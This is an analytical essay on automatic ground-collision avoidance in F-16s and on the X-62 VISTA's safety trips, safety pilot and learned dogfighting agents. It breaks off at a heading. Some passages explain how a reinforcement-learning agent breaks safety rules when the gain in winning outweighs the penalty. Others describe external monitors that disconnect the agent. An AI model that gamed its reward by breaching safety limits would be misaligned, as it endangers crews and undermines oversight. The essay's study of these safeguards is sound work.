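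Auto-GCAS has not yet been used enough in service to show with 95 per cent confidence that it prevents at least 98 per cent of collisions, which would take about 149 real emergencies without a miss. Eleven F-16 saves would support a figure of only about 76 per cent, and only if there were no misses, which a list of saves would not include.

By Shapiro's count, the research flights add 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, but only in scripted dives. A forecast of real crashes must also account for failed sensors and pilots who have switched the system off.

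Before fielding, the Air Force forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft, ten people and $530 million over the F-16's remaining service life. The official count of people saved passed ten within about six years, so either the forecast was too low or some of those people would have survived anyway. The forecast implies about 0.7 deaths per aircraft lost, the same ratio as the 24 deaths in 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004, while Crowell's figure of 15 assumes that everyone aboard would have died. At the forecast's ratio, losing 11 F-16s would have meant about eight deaths, though that is probably too low for pilots who were unconscious or disoriented and so unlikely to eject.

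### Ground collisions before and after 2014

Calculating a crash rate requires flying hours as well as crash counts, and missing hours had held Auto-GCAS back once before. According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the program based on earlier accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind that data and found that it left out flying hours. He obtained the hours, checked the mishap reports and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

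The public tallies of saves since 2014 have no denominators either, but they can be roughly checked against the earlier crash rate. The 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 average about 2.6 a year, and the eleven F-16 saves in the eight years after fielding average about 1.4. The Safety Center told Popular Science that roughly two-thirds of F-16s had the system in 2022, and two-thirds of the old crash rate would be about 1.7 a year. The rate of saves is therefore about what one would expect if most of them prevented real crashes. However, the Air Force flew more F-16s in the 1990s, so the agreement may be partly chance.

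Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that Auto-GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. This matches the prediction of a test pilot, reported by Fabara, who expected before fielding that the collision rate would fall to nearly zero. Price may well be right, but he gave no collision rate per flying hour, and his laboratory helped develop the system. Comparing the equipped fleet's accident reports with its flying hours would settle the matter, which a count of saves can't do.

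Official figures also differ on the share of aircraft lost to ground collisions. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26 per cent, while the laboratory's earlier release gives roughly half for F-16s. Both attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. The 26 per cent figure may cover more types of aircraft.

The F-35 has a shorter record with Auto-GCAS. By 28 July 2020, 92 per cent of the Air Force's F-35As had software that could run the system, but Wright reported no F-35A saves. The F-35 program office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life.

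### Crashes that Auto-GCAS could not prevent

Several of the clearest cases come from Taiwan, whose older F-16s did not have the system. NOWnews lists a 2018 crash into a mountain after faulty guidance from controllers, and crashes in 2020 and 2022 after pilots passed out. Taiwan asked for Auto-GCAS after the 2018 crash. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that installing it on the older jets, which had analogue flight controls, required new wiring, structural work and a special hybrid flight control computer. Taiwan finished upgrading 139 F-16s in 2023 without Auto-GCAS.

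On 6 January 2026 one of the upgraded aircraft disappeared off Taiwan's east coast at night. Its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or working out his altitude. He radioed that he was ejecting, and two days later searchers had not found him.

Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against the seemingly obvious explanation, the absence of Auto-GCAS. He told NOWnews that the system takes data from the mission computer and would not have worked with that computer down. The upgrade had replaced three separate units, including the electronics behind the head-up display, with that computer. If Huang is right, a single fault could cut off information that both the pilot and Auto-GCAS needed.

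A US F-16C crashed in a field in South Korea in 2023 after a partial loss of electrical power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). The 98 per cent forecast does not apply to this crash, which was not a controlled flight into terrain in the usual sense because the aircraft was not in working order. A power failure can also shut down the navigation equipment that Auto-GCAS depends on, but the partial power loss alone does not establish that this happened here.

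Auto-GCAS does not prevent midair collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory has developed a combined system, Auto ICAS, that guards against both ground and midair collisions, and flew it successfully in 2017. Each aircraft must receive the others' positions, but the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for service. Amy Burns, the program's manager, said the system still lacked a fast, encrypted link.

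More air forces are adopting the ground-collision system. After the January crash, Taiwan's military asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up the work, and the United States released new flight-control software for joint testing in July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a similar system, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. The US Navy will begin installing Auto-GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

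### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the system, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides that the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017. Mark Skoog, who managed the flight tests for NASA, told the agency in 2016 that opinion had reversed completely within weeks of the system entering service. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Safety Center, described to Cremedas a slower change over his 18 years of working with pilots, from disliking the idea of a computer flying their aircraft to naming friends it might have saved. Both men had argued for the system, so they are not neutral, but researchers also interviewed pilots directly.

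Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led the first study from 2012 to 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In the part that Lyons and colleagues report, 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards answered an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes. The researchers transcribed the interviews and looked for common themes without setting categories in advance. They defined trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in relation to something else, which suits a system that takes the controls close to the ground.

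The pilots cared most about false alarms, which the late, aggressive recovery was designed to avoid. Seeing for themselves that the system was reliable in testing raised their trust further. The chevrons on the head-up display also helped, because they let pilots anticipate the takeover, as did the recovery's similarity to what pilots learn to do.

These findings come from a small group who had helped test the system, and Skoog was one of the study's authors. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the project's engineers and attribute part of the project's success to a close fit between the engineering and test-pilot cultures. Line pilots who receive the software as an update have no such connection with its designers.

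Two later studies examined operational pilots. One was an online survey of 142 pilots, about 12 per cent of whom reported having experienced an activation, so most were judging the system largely by training and reputation. For the other, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They found that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, and the lives saved raised their trust. To the researchers' surprise, pilots did not think an activation harmed their reputation.

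Some pilots complained of nuisance activations, especially on strafing runs. A tester from the Air Force's 422nd squadron told Jaros that his unit had seen three in 1,000 flying hours. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 115 hours to one per 1,600. He said that pilots who strafed too slowly and too shallow, or too fast and too steep, would trigger a recovery, while those who kept to the planned speeds and angles would not. The protection also matters in strafing. Captain George Houghton died in June 2009 when he failed to pull out of a night strafing pass in an F-16 that could warn him but could not pull up by itself.

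Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worried that a pilot who believed Auto-GCAS would always save him might fly more aggressively, using the chevrons to judge how close to the ground he could go. The field study by Ho and colleagues gave this some support, finding that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. An F-35 test director warned pilots against over-reliance during the aircraft's trials, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*. If pilots do fly differently because of Auto-GCAS, the count of saves is also harder to interpret, because some of the dives it stopped might never have happened without it.

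## The safety trips and safety pilot on the X-62

The X-62A is a modified F-16 whose safety trips protect it from experimental flight controls, whereas Auto-GCAS protects an ordinary F-16 from its pilot's mistakes. The trips had been in use for more than twenty years before anyone connected a learned agent to the aircraft.

The aircraft left the F-16 production line late in assembly for modification and first flew in April 1992, according to *VISTA – a 21st Century Testbed* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing by the program managers at the Test Pilot School and its contractor. The Air Force called it the NF-16D VISTA, for Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. It imitated other aircraft so that pilots could feel how a design handled before it flew. In 1996 and 1998 it simulated the F-22, an Indian light fighter, Lockheed Martin's Joint Strike Fighter and NASA's uncrewed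 X-38. It moved to Edwards in October 2000, and the school has since used it to show students both good and dangerous handling. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A on 14 June 2021 (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*).

### From the agent to the control surfaces

By 2021 the aircraft's research computers were badly out of date. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, compared them to the coloured iMacs of the late 1990s. The Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million on an upgrade with three main parts.

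The VISTA Simulation System (VSS) makes the X-62, a modified F-16, fly like a different aircraft. It reads commands from the cockpit or the agent and moves the X-62's control surfaces and throttle to produce the motion the imitated aircraft would have. Calspan, which has long helped operate the X-62, designed the new version of the system.

Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm improves the X-62's imitation of other aircraft. It uses an onboard mathematical model to predict the other aircraft's response to each command, then works out how the F-16's control surfaces must move to match it. If a pull on the stick would raise a drone's nose at 5 degrees a second and an F-16's at 10, the algorithm would move the F-16's tail roughly half as far. An older method, response feedback, measures the F-16's own motion and adjusts the controls in proportion to it. Thurling and Landers noted that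 model following can cover the whole flight envelope, including conditions in which an aircraft's response is not proportional to the command.

The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), also from Lockheed Martin, hosts the agent and passes its commands to the simulation. It runs on a mission computer nicknamed the Einstein Box, according to Monch's *First Engagement of AI on a Tactical Aircraft*. The agent flies a simulated aircraft and the VSS makes the real one follow, so the agent never commands the real aircraft directly.

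In the first agent flights, in December 2022, the X-62 simulated an F-16. Cotting explained that the school does this even when studying the F-16, because individual jets differ slightly from the rest of the fleet. It should also reduce the difference between the simulator a learned agent trained in and the aircraft it flies, but only as far as the VSS can compensate for the real jet's differences.

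Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) describes the new software as running alongside the F-16's original flight control computer without replacing it. The VSS flight took place on 20 September 2022, less than three months before an agent first flew the aircraft.

### What happens in a safety trip

The safety pilot first flies the X-62 to the planned altitude and speed. The person in the other seat loads the simulated aircraft, and the safety pilot engages the simulation. The person in the other seat then uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS, and the crew press a button to hand control to the agent.

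From then on the monitor compares the aircraft's state with more than 200 limits. The examples Hobbs and colleagues give in the Have Leash analysis include limits on angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll angle, roll rate, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The surface limits can let the monitor act early, because an agent that moved the tail rapidly back and forth could exceed a rate limit before the aircraft had moved much.

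As the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, along with the agent and the simulated aircraft behind them. The jet goes back to flying as an F-16 and steadies, and then the safety pilot takes over. The F-16's own flight control computer probably steadies the jet, since Hobbs and colleagues describe the trip as a return to the F-16's normal flying qualities.

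Gray told The Air Current that the experience can be "disconcerting". After a trip, he said, "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". Part of the reason is that disconnecting the agent does not change where the aircraft is pointing. At a true airspeed of 440 knots with the nose 30 degrees down, an F-16 loses about 370 feet of altitude every second until someone raises the nose. The pilot has to let the aircraft settle while the ground is still getting closer, which may be why Gray advises taking a breath.

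After a safety trip on the X-62, the pilot has a controllable aircraft but must fly the recovery himself, which Auto-GCAS would do automatically. A trip in a steep dive is therefore safe only if he is conscious and has enough height to recover.

### Who does the checking

Published descriptions differ on which part of the aircraft runs the monitor. Cotting said the VSS disengages itself when it breaks a limit of its "safety sandbox", and Hobbs and colleagues also put the monitor and the switch inside the VSS. Calspan says the aircraft can disengage the VSS if it detects unsafe commands, which suggests a monitor outside the VSS. Thurling and Landers's diagram appears to place the automatic monitors between the simulation and the control surfaces, and they list a separate unit for "engage logic" alongside the two simulation computers.

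Where the monitor runs affects how much of the trips' track record carries over to the upgraded aircraft. The Air Current reports that the trips were unchanged by the upgrade, while the Air Force replaced the VSS. Both are true if the monitor runs on equipment that the engineers didn't change. If it runs on the new computers, only the limits and the logic can have stayed the same, and the earlier record would be weaker evidence. Cotting said that the first test flights after the upgrade checked that the F-16's flight controls and the automatic disengagement still worked.

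In the Air Force Test Center announcement *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, the Air Force credits the aircraft with "30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections". For nearly all of that time, people were flying simulated aircraft and conventional control laws. The record is still relevant to learned agents because the trips respond to what the aircraft does, and the school has deliberately made it handle badly for its students. But a learned agent could find a dangerous combination of speed, attitude and load that students and control engineers may not have found, with every monitored quantity still within its limit.

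### A smaller envelope, and the room it leaves

The trips act at the edge of an experimental envelope that lies inside the F-16's own. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this margin gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft if a test goes wrong. Without it, the safety pilot would take over after a trip with the jet already at its limit.

Thurling and Landers gave the aircraft's limits as of 2001. With the simulation engaged, it could fly at up to 440 knots calibrated airspeed, 16 degrees angle of attack, and load factors between −2.44 and 6.8 g. An ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. Their chart also has speed lines at 550 and 800 knots, which appear to mark VISTA with the simulation off and a standard F-16. The limits may have changed since, but the trips are reportedly still in place, which suggests that the limits are still similar.

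How much time the margin allows depends on the limit. If the aircraft reaches 440 knots in a 30-degree dive with thrust just balancing drag, gravity adds about 9.5 knots every second. It would take more than 11 seconds to reach 550 knots, which gives a safety pilot time to notice and respond. Load factor can change much faster. If an agent pulled through 6.8 g at 4 g per second, the rate at which the 1998 Auto-GCAS prototype built up its pull, the aircraft would reach 9 g in just over half a second. Few pilots could recognise a fault and disconnect the agent in that time. For changes this fast, the automatic trip has to disconnect the agent, and the margin mainly gives the aircraft room to settle afterwards.

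The lower load limit also protects the safety pilot. An agent that held the X-62 in a turn like the Arizona student's could incapacitate the pilot meant to back it up. Hobbs and colleagues list this hazard, noting that a controller can stay within its safe limits and still physically stress the pilot. A pull of 6.8 g is easier to withstand than 9 g, but it can still make an unprepared pilot lose consciousness.

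### The safety pilot

The safety pilot is an experienced F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62. Breaking Defense reported in January 2023 that only three people were qualified for the role. The safety pilot normally sits in the back, which Thurling and Landers describe as the seat with the pilot in command and all the primary aircraft controls. The person in front is usually an engineer running the simulation or the agent, and needs only to pass a flight physical. The Have Leash analysis instead puts the safety pilot in front so that he can keep the lead aircraft in sight, because the forward view from the rear seat is poorer.

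The safety pilot can shut off the agent at any time and for any reason, including those no monitor checks. Thurling and Landers argued in 2001 that this made the aircraft well suited to testing drone software. With a pilot aboard, testers did not need the self-destruct equipment that an uncrewed aircraft may have to carry, and a mistake in mission planning would not end the program. They could also test failures more aggressively. In *Modified X-62 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* (Foose, 2022), Matthew Niemiec of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a safety pilot would let his team test autonomy ten times as fast. He said this months before any agent flew and gave no breakdown of the figure.

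Public accounts of the agents' flights give more detail about the pilot's actions than about automatic trips. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that pilots never had to use the safety switch in the dogfights over Edwards. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (Hatch and Kozaitis) reports that neither Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who flew in the front seat on 2 May 2024, nor the safety pilot touched the controls during that flight. Neither statement rules out an automatic trip, which needs no action from the crew. A count of trips per flight hour and the limit that caused each one would be much better evidence of how the agents behaved near the edge of the envelope.

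### What "low risk" means

Gray's claim that every test was "low risk" refers to a formal category in Air Force test safety review. The Air Force Test Center (2022), which oversees testing at Edwards, reissued its rules for that review in November 2022, shortly before the first agent flights. The test team writes a safety plan that lists the hazards specific to the test and the steps to control them. Reviewers from outside the team examine the plan and confirm or change the team's proposed risk level. A commander then accepts the remaining risk, and higher risks require a more senior commander.

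The risk level combines the severity of a possible mishap with the reviewers' estimate of its probability. A crash of the X-62 could kill two people and would destroy the only aircraft of its kind, so the low rating must rest on the judgment that a crash was very improbable.

That judgment takes the safeguards into account. According to the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), the review board rates the risk that remains with every safety procedure in place as low, medium or high. Medium and high mean a risk beyond normal operations, which fits Gray's comparison with ordinary F-16 flying. The rating therefore applies to the agent, trips, safety pilot and test plan together. The same agent in an F-16 without the trips and the safety pilot would need a new review, and the first rating would not predict the second.

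"Low" is a routine risk category. The Air Force Test Center also has a lower one, "negligible," and approval of low-risk work can be delegated well down the chain of command. The 96th Test Wing (2020), which tests aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, moved that approval from the group commander to the squadron commander. The baseline is also military flying, and ordinary F-16 flights have their own accident rate.

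Gray flew as a safety pilot in the program, so he knows the tests well, but he is describing his own team's work. The rating is a forecast that experienced people made before the flights, not a measurement taken afterwards. The Test Center warns its staff not to assume that a test is safe because a board approved it.

### Changing an agent between flights

On 9 December 2022 the X-62 flew with one team's agent, landed, and took off less than two hours later with another team's. The flights were for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which covers close-range dogfighting, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) program, which covers fights beyond visual range. According to a laboratory release on the December campaign, engineers switched agents on board in minutes. An AACO official said in the release that his team could fly an agent, update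 it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

Airworthiness approval and test safety review are separate checks, and each has its own reason for allowing the agent to fly. The agent is not among the parts of the aircraft that have to be airworthy, because the F-16's own flight controls work without it and the trips can disconnect it. In 2001, Thurling and Landers labelled the simulation computers "NOT safety of flight critical" and said the computers' software could be changed in under an hour. For the same reason, engineers could move the new VSS to Linux, a general-purpose operating system rarely used in flight-critical computers.

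The safety review covers the hazards of the test, so a retrained agent adds no new hazard if the plan already assumes that the agent may do anything the trips allow. The Test Center's 2022 rules also let teams make minor changes to a safety plan without going back to the approving commander. Major changes still need approval, and a new agent could count as one if it needed a wider envelope or a different kind of manoeuvre. The AACO official's remark implies, but does not state, that a new version of the agent did not trigger a fresh airworthiness review.

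Revising an agent takes hours once it has gone through most of its preparation. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ACE teams ran their agents in a software simulation, then in one that included the real hardware, before any live flight. One team got a new type of neural network from training to live flight within six months. The X-62 can act as its own ground simulator, which shortens the hardware step. Cotting gave similar figures for control systems in general, saying that a new one takes years to put on an ordinary aircraft but a few months on VISTA, where later changes can be made overnight. The safety trips save the most time on these later changes, because each revision doesn't have to be proven safe by itself.

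### What the trips do not cover

The safety trips monitor the state of the X-62 itself. Avoiding collisions, staying inside the airspace and following the rules of practice combat depend on things outside the aircraft, and the Have Leash analysis assigns these jobs to other parts of the system. In that plan, a separate safety filter would keep the test aircraft away from its leader and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map, with the safety pilot as backup.

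Other aircraft posed little danger in December 2022 because the agents' opponents were simulated. When the X-62 flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, the trips could not have detected a collision course, but the safety pilots could have seen one and disconnected the agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter designed to prevent collisions and keep an aircraft within set boundaries, but its developers had tested it only in simulation, with a neural network flying a model of the X-62.

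The agents had first responsibility for staying within the airspace boundaries, with the crew ready to step in if they failed. The laboratory's release says that the agents manoeuvred while keeping to the real limits of the range. This is a creditable result, but it meant that an unverified component was enforcing one of its own safety limits. The safety pilot could also check the instruments against what he saw out of the window, which no automatic system on the aircraft could do.

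The rules of combat include minimum distances from other aircraft and a minimum altitude. The safety trips could not check these, so they were left to the agents' training and the safety pilot's judgment. Later work on the X-62 has tried to shift some of this responsibility to software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter flown with a human pilot giving the commands. A 2026 test called HAVE HOLIDAYS tried out extra rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that engineers are also fitting a new radar, and that they expect to finish by the end of 2026 and resume more elaborate tests early in 2027. A radar could give a future monitor the positions of other aircraft,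 even those that do not transmit them.

Auto-GCAS was built to prevent collisions with terrain, but no public source says whether it was installed or active on the X-62 while AI agents flew the aircraft. The hardware may have allowed it. Thurling and Landers describe a Block 30 airframe with the digital flight control computer of a Block 40, one of the versions that the Air Force later equipped with Auto-GCAS through a software update. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* says that VISTA also helped develop the combined system for preventing ground and midair collisions.

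Other evidence suggests that the testers did not rely on automatic recovery. In Have Raider, a 2015 VISTA test in which a conventional autopilot joined formation with another aircraft, the midair collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection. The Have Leash plan relies on a minimum altitude to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground and does not mention Auto-GCAS as a backup. Without a statement from the Air Force, people outside the program cannot count the X-62 flights as a case of Auto-GCAS protecting an aircraft from a learned agent.

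## The learned agents' flights of 2022 to 2024

The learned agents that flew the X-62 began in a simulator, where crashes were harmless and safety trips unnecessary. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. Heron Systems, which Shield AI bought the following year, built the winning agent. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight.

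*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest as a test of whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres at all. The contest was preparation for ACE, which DARPA had begun in 2019 to raise pilots' trust in automated air combat. ACE started with dogfighting because human pilots do too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots have to master close-range manoeuvring before moving on to missions such as escort or attacking air defences.

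The 5–0 score is a poor guide to how the agent would have done in a real practice fight. According to The Washington Times (2024), its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. An agent with no minimum distance to keep can press an attack to a range at which a careful pilot would break off, and in a simulator it can lose only the round. The score might have been the same under training rules, but the contest did not test that.

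ACE had planned to move from simulation to smaller aircraft before putting agents on a full-size fighter. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the program's manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the X-62 let the program skip the smaller aircraft and save a year or more. The agents' first real aircraft was therefore an F-16 with two people in it, and the trips and the safety pilot had to make up for the skipped step.

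### Training an agent to win and to obey the rules

An ACE agent had an easier view of the fight than a human pilot has. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the agent received the opponent's state as fewer than 100 numbers and did not have to work it out from sensors. It flew with stick, rudder and throttle commands, as a pilot does. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that an agent in direct control of the tail and wing surfaces would probably fail. The F-16's airframe does not settle back into steady flight after a disturbance, so its flight control computer has to correct it constantly.

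The agents learned mostly by fighting simulated dogfights. Hefron told reporters that ACE's agents taught themselves over "billions" of simulated runs and did not study records of human fights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the company's machine-learning engineers, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day. Shield AI kept its best agents in a league, where they met increasingly strong opponents. One AlphaDogfight entry combined several policies, each specialised in one part of a fight, with a selector that chose among them from moment to moment.

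Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the designers score, so the agents would not keep a safety rule unless breaking it cost them something. The usual method is to subtract a penalty. Suppose a win is worth *W* and a loss *L*, and cutting inside the minimum distance raises the chance of winning by Δ*p*. If each breach costs a penalty *c*, the agent does better by breaking the rule whenever

Δ*p* · (*W* − *L*) > *c*.

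If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a move that raises the chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent is worth 0.2. A safety penalty of 0.1 would not deter the agent from making that move, but a penalty of 0.5 would. A very large penalty can produce an agent that avoids close fights altogether, which would make it useless to a program that studies them. These numbers are illustrative, as the public accounts of ACE give no reward values, but the trade-off is general. It helps explain why Shield AI says it aimed for "near-zero" safety violations in flight rather than zero.

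Hefron said that the early simulations, in which the agents consistently beat human pilots, had no rules requiring the agents "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. The teams added those rules before any live flight. Without them, an agent would probably still not have broken the X-62, because the trips would have disconnected the agent first, at 6.8 g if the limits of 2001 still applied. But the trips would have ended the first hard turn of any agent that expected to pull 9 g, so the teams had to train the agents with a load limit just to collect data.

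Shield AI gives an altitude floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. It calls these limits "knock-it-off" criteria, after the radio call that ends a practice fight. Before an agent flew, the company required it to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the simulated fights it began on the offensive, and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. Engineers also scored how smoothly it moved the controls and how accurately it fired the gun.

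The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, the software that connected every team's agent to the aircraft. According to APL, the software contained the training rules, safety protocols and simulated weapons, and kept the pilots and the test team on the ground informed during a flight. Before Secretary Kendall's flight in 2024, APL staff checked the software's record of safety and training rules for problems. APL was also one of the four developers that supplied agents, though Aerospace America describes its agent as a benchmark for the other three.

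Some accounts of the flights do not separate these trained and programmed rules from the safety trips. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the trips as part of the agents and says they also prevent collisions and improper weapons use. The program update quoted in DefenseScoop (2024) instead lists collision avoidance, flight envelope protection and combat training rules as requirements that the team trained and tested the agents to meet.

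A trip disconnects the agent whatever it has learned, while training only makes a breach less likely, and mainly in situations like those the agent met in simulation. The trips took no account of other aircraft, so in a dogfight the agents' training had to prevent collisions, with the pilots in both aircraft as the backup.

### December 2022: simulated opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights with agents in control between 1 and 16 December 2022. Shephard Media's *US Air Force AI-powered F-16 training jet takes the skies* reports a total of more than 17 flight hours, an average of about 85 minutes a flight.

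Other figures from the time are harder to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* reports that the team had planned to start on 1 December but first flew on the 9th. The school's director of research said he could fly the X-62 twice a day. At that rate, flying every weekday from Friday the 9th to Friday the 16th would make 12 flights. But the manager of AACO, the beyond-visual-range program, told the outlet that ACE had flown about eight sorties and AACO about six, a total of 14. Some flights may have carried agents from both programs, since engineers could switch agents on board within minutes, or the two numbers may have been rough.

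The AACO agents performed basic flying and navigation tasks, then fought one opponent at a time from beyond visual range. The ACE agents, which came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, fought at close range. All opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron said each flight included numerous test points with different starting conditions and adversaries.

He reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said testers should expect when moving from a simulator to an aircraft. He did not say what the differences were. Shield AI's engineer later gave one example. On early test flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too fast when it went for a gunshot, which made the fights "challenging". The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties the allowed closing speed to the distance, and the engineers built it into the training.

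Such a rule helps because if an aircraft at distance *R* may close no faster than *R*/*T*, the time left before a collision never falls below *T*. Shield AI does not give the numbers, but if *T* were ten seconds, the agent could close at 300 feet a second from 3,000 feet away and at only 150 from 1,500. An agent still closing at 300 feet a second at 1,500 feet would be less than two seconds from the 1,000-foot limit, and the safety pilot would have almost no time to decide whether it was about to break off.

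The company says the change immediately improved precision and safety, which implies that the earlier agents had been less safe in this respect. The episode also shows that a simulator score can leave out things pilots care about. The agent had presumably met its performance goals before flying, but the pilots still didn't like how it approached them or its simulated targets.

Data from each test flight went back into the simulator, where the agents trained on it, according to the Associated Press report *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024). Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". In April 2024, after 16 months of flying and retraining, Hefron said that there were still gaps between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*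 (2024).

### September 2023: a crewed F-16

By September 2023 the X-62 had completed 21 test flights for ACE in three periods, according to The War Zone. It is unclear whether the 21 include the AACO flights of December 2022. If all 12 flights from that month count, nine were left for the other two periods, or about 13 if only ACE's eight or so count. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the first dogfight with a crewed aircraft, but the announcement from Edwards Air Force Base includes the dogfights among them.

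Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of what the base calls flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 a flight. That number reflects how fast the engineers worked, but not how much the agents' behaviour changed, because a network's behaviour is stored in its weights and engineers can retrain it without editing code. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said that the team loaded new software while the X-62 waited at the end of the runway, and switched between versions of an agent in the air. This pace is remarkable for aviation, but it also means that the flight hours don't add up to a long record for any one agent.

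The software was "flight-critical" in that it flew the aircraft, but a fault in it should not have caused a crash as long as the trips and the safety pilot responded correctly.

The dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The X-62 carried two pilots, and its opponents were ordinary F-16s flown by humans. DARPA announced the flights seven months later in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), calling them the first in which AI algorithms flew an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. Valpiani said students at the Test Pilot School had a major part in designing the tests. The team varied the starting positions, sometimes starting one aircraft at a disadvantage.

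The agents first flew defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. The order makes sense as a safety measure. The attacker largely decides how close the two aircraft get, so the human pilot had that control until the agent began to fly offensively. In a nose-to-nose pass, the human and the agent both control the distance, and they have the least time to correct a mistake.

In the closest passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That must be their closing speed, because neither could have flown that fast in these tests. In 2001, the X-62's limit with its simulation running was 440 knots, a true speed of about 615 miles an hour at 15,000 feet, so two F-16s flying at each other at 600 miles an hour each would match the reported speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2, or about 1,440 miles an hour at that height, which is also too fast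 for one aircraft under these limits and is probably a loose version of the same closing speed.

In such a pass, at 1,200 miles an hour, the aircraft close by 1,760 feet every second. If they were on a collision course and one safety pilot wanted to open a gap of 1,000 feet, a steady sideways acceleration of 5 g would take about 3.5 seconds to move his aircraft that far. In that time the two would close by some 6,200 feet, so he would have to see the problem from more than a mile away, before counting the time to react, disconnect the agent and roll. If both pilots turned away from each other, they would need about 2.5 seconds and 4,400 feet. A minimum distance alone is therefore not enough protection in a head-on pass, because the outcome is already settled by the time the aircraft reach it. The crew has to judge where the paths are heading.

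Hefron, who has flown with the agents, said that flying with them "wasn't terribly different" from flying with student pilots, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either. The comparison fits the safety pilot's job, which is close to an instructor's. But an instructor has seen many students make the same mistakes, and can ask a student what he was trying to do.

### Measuring trust

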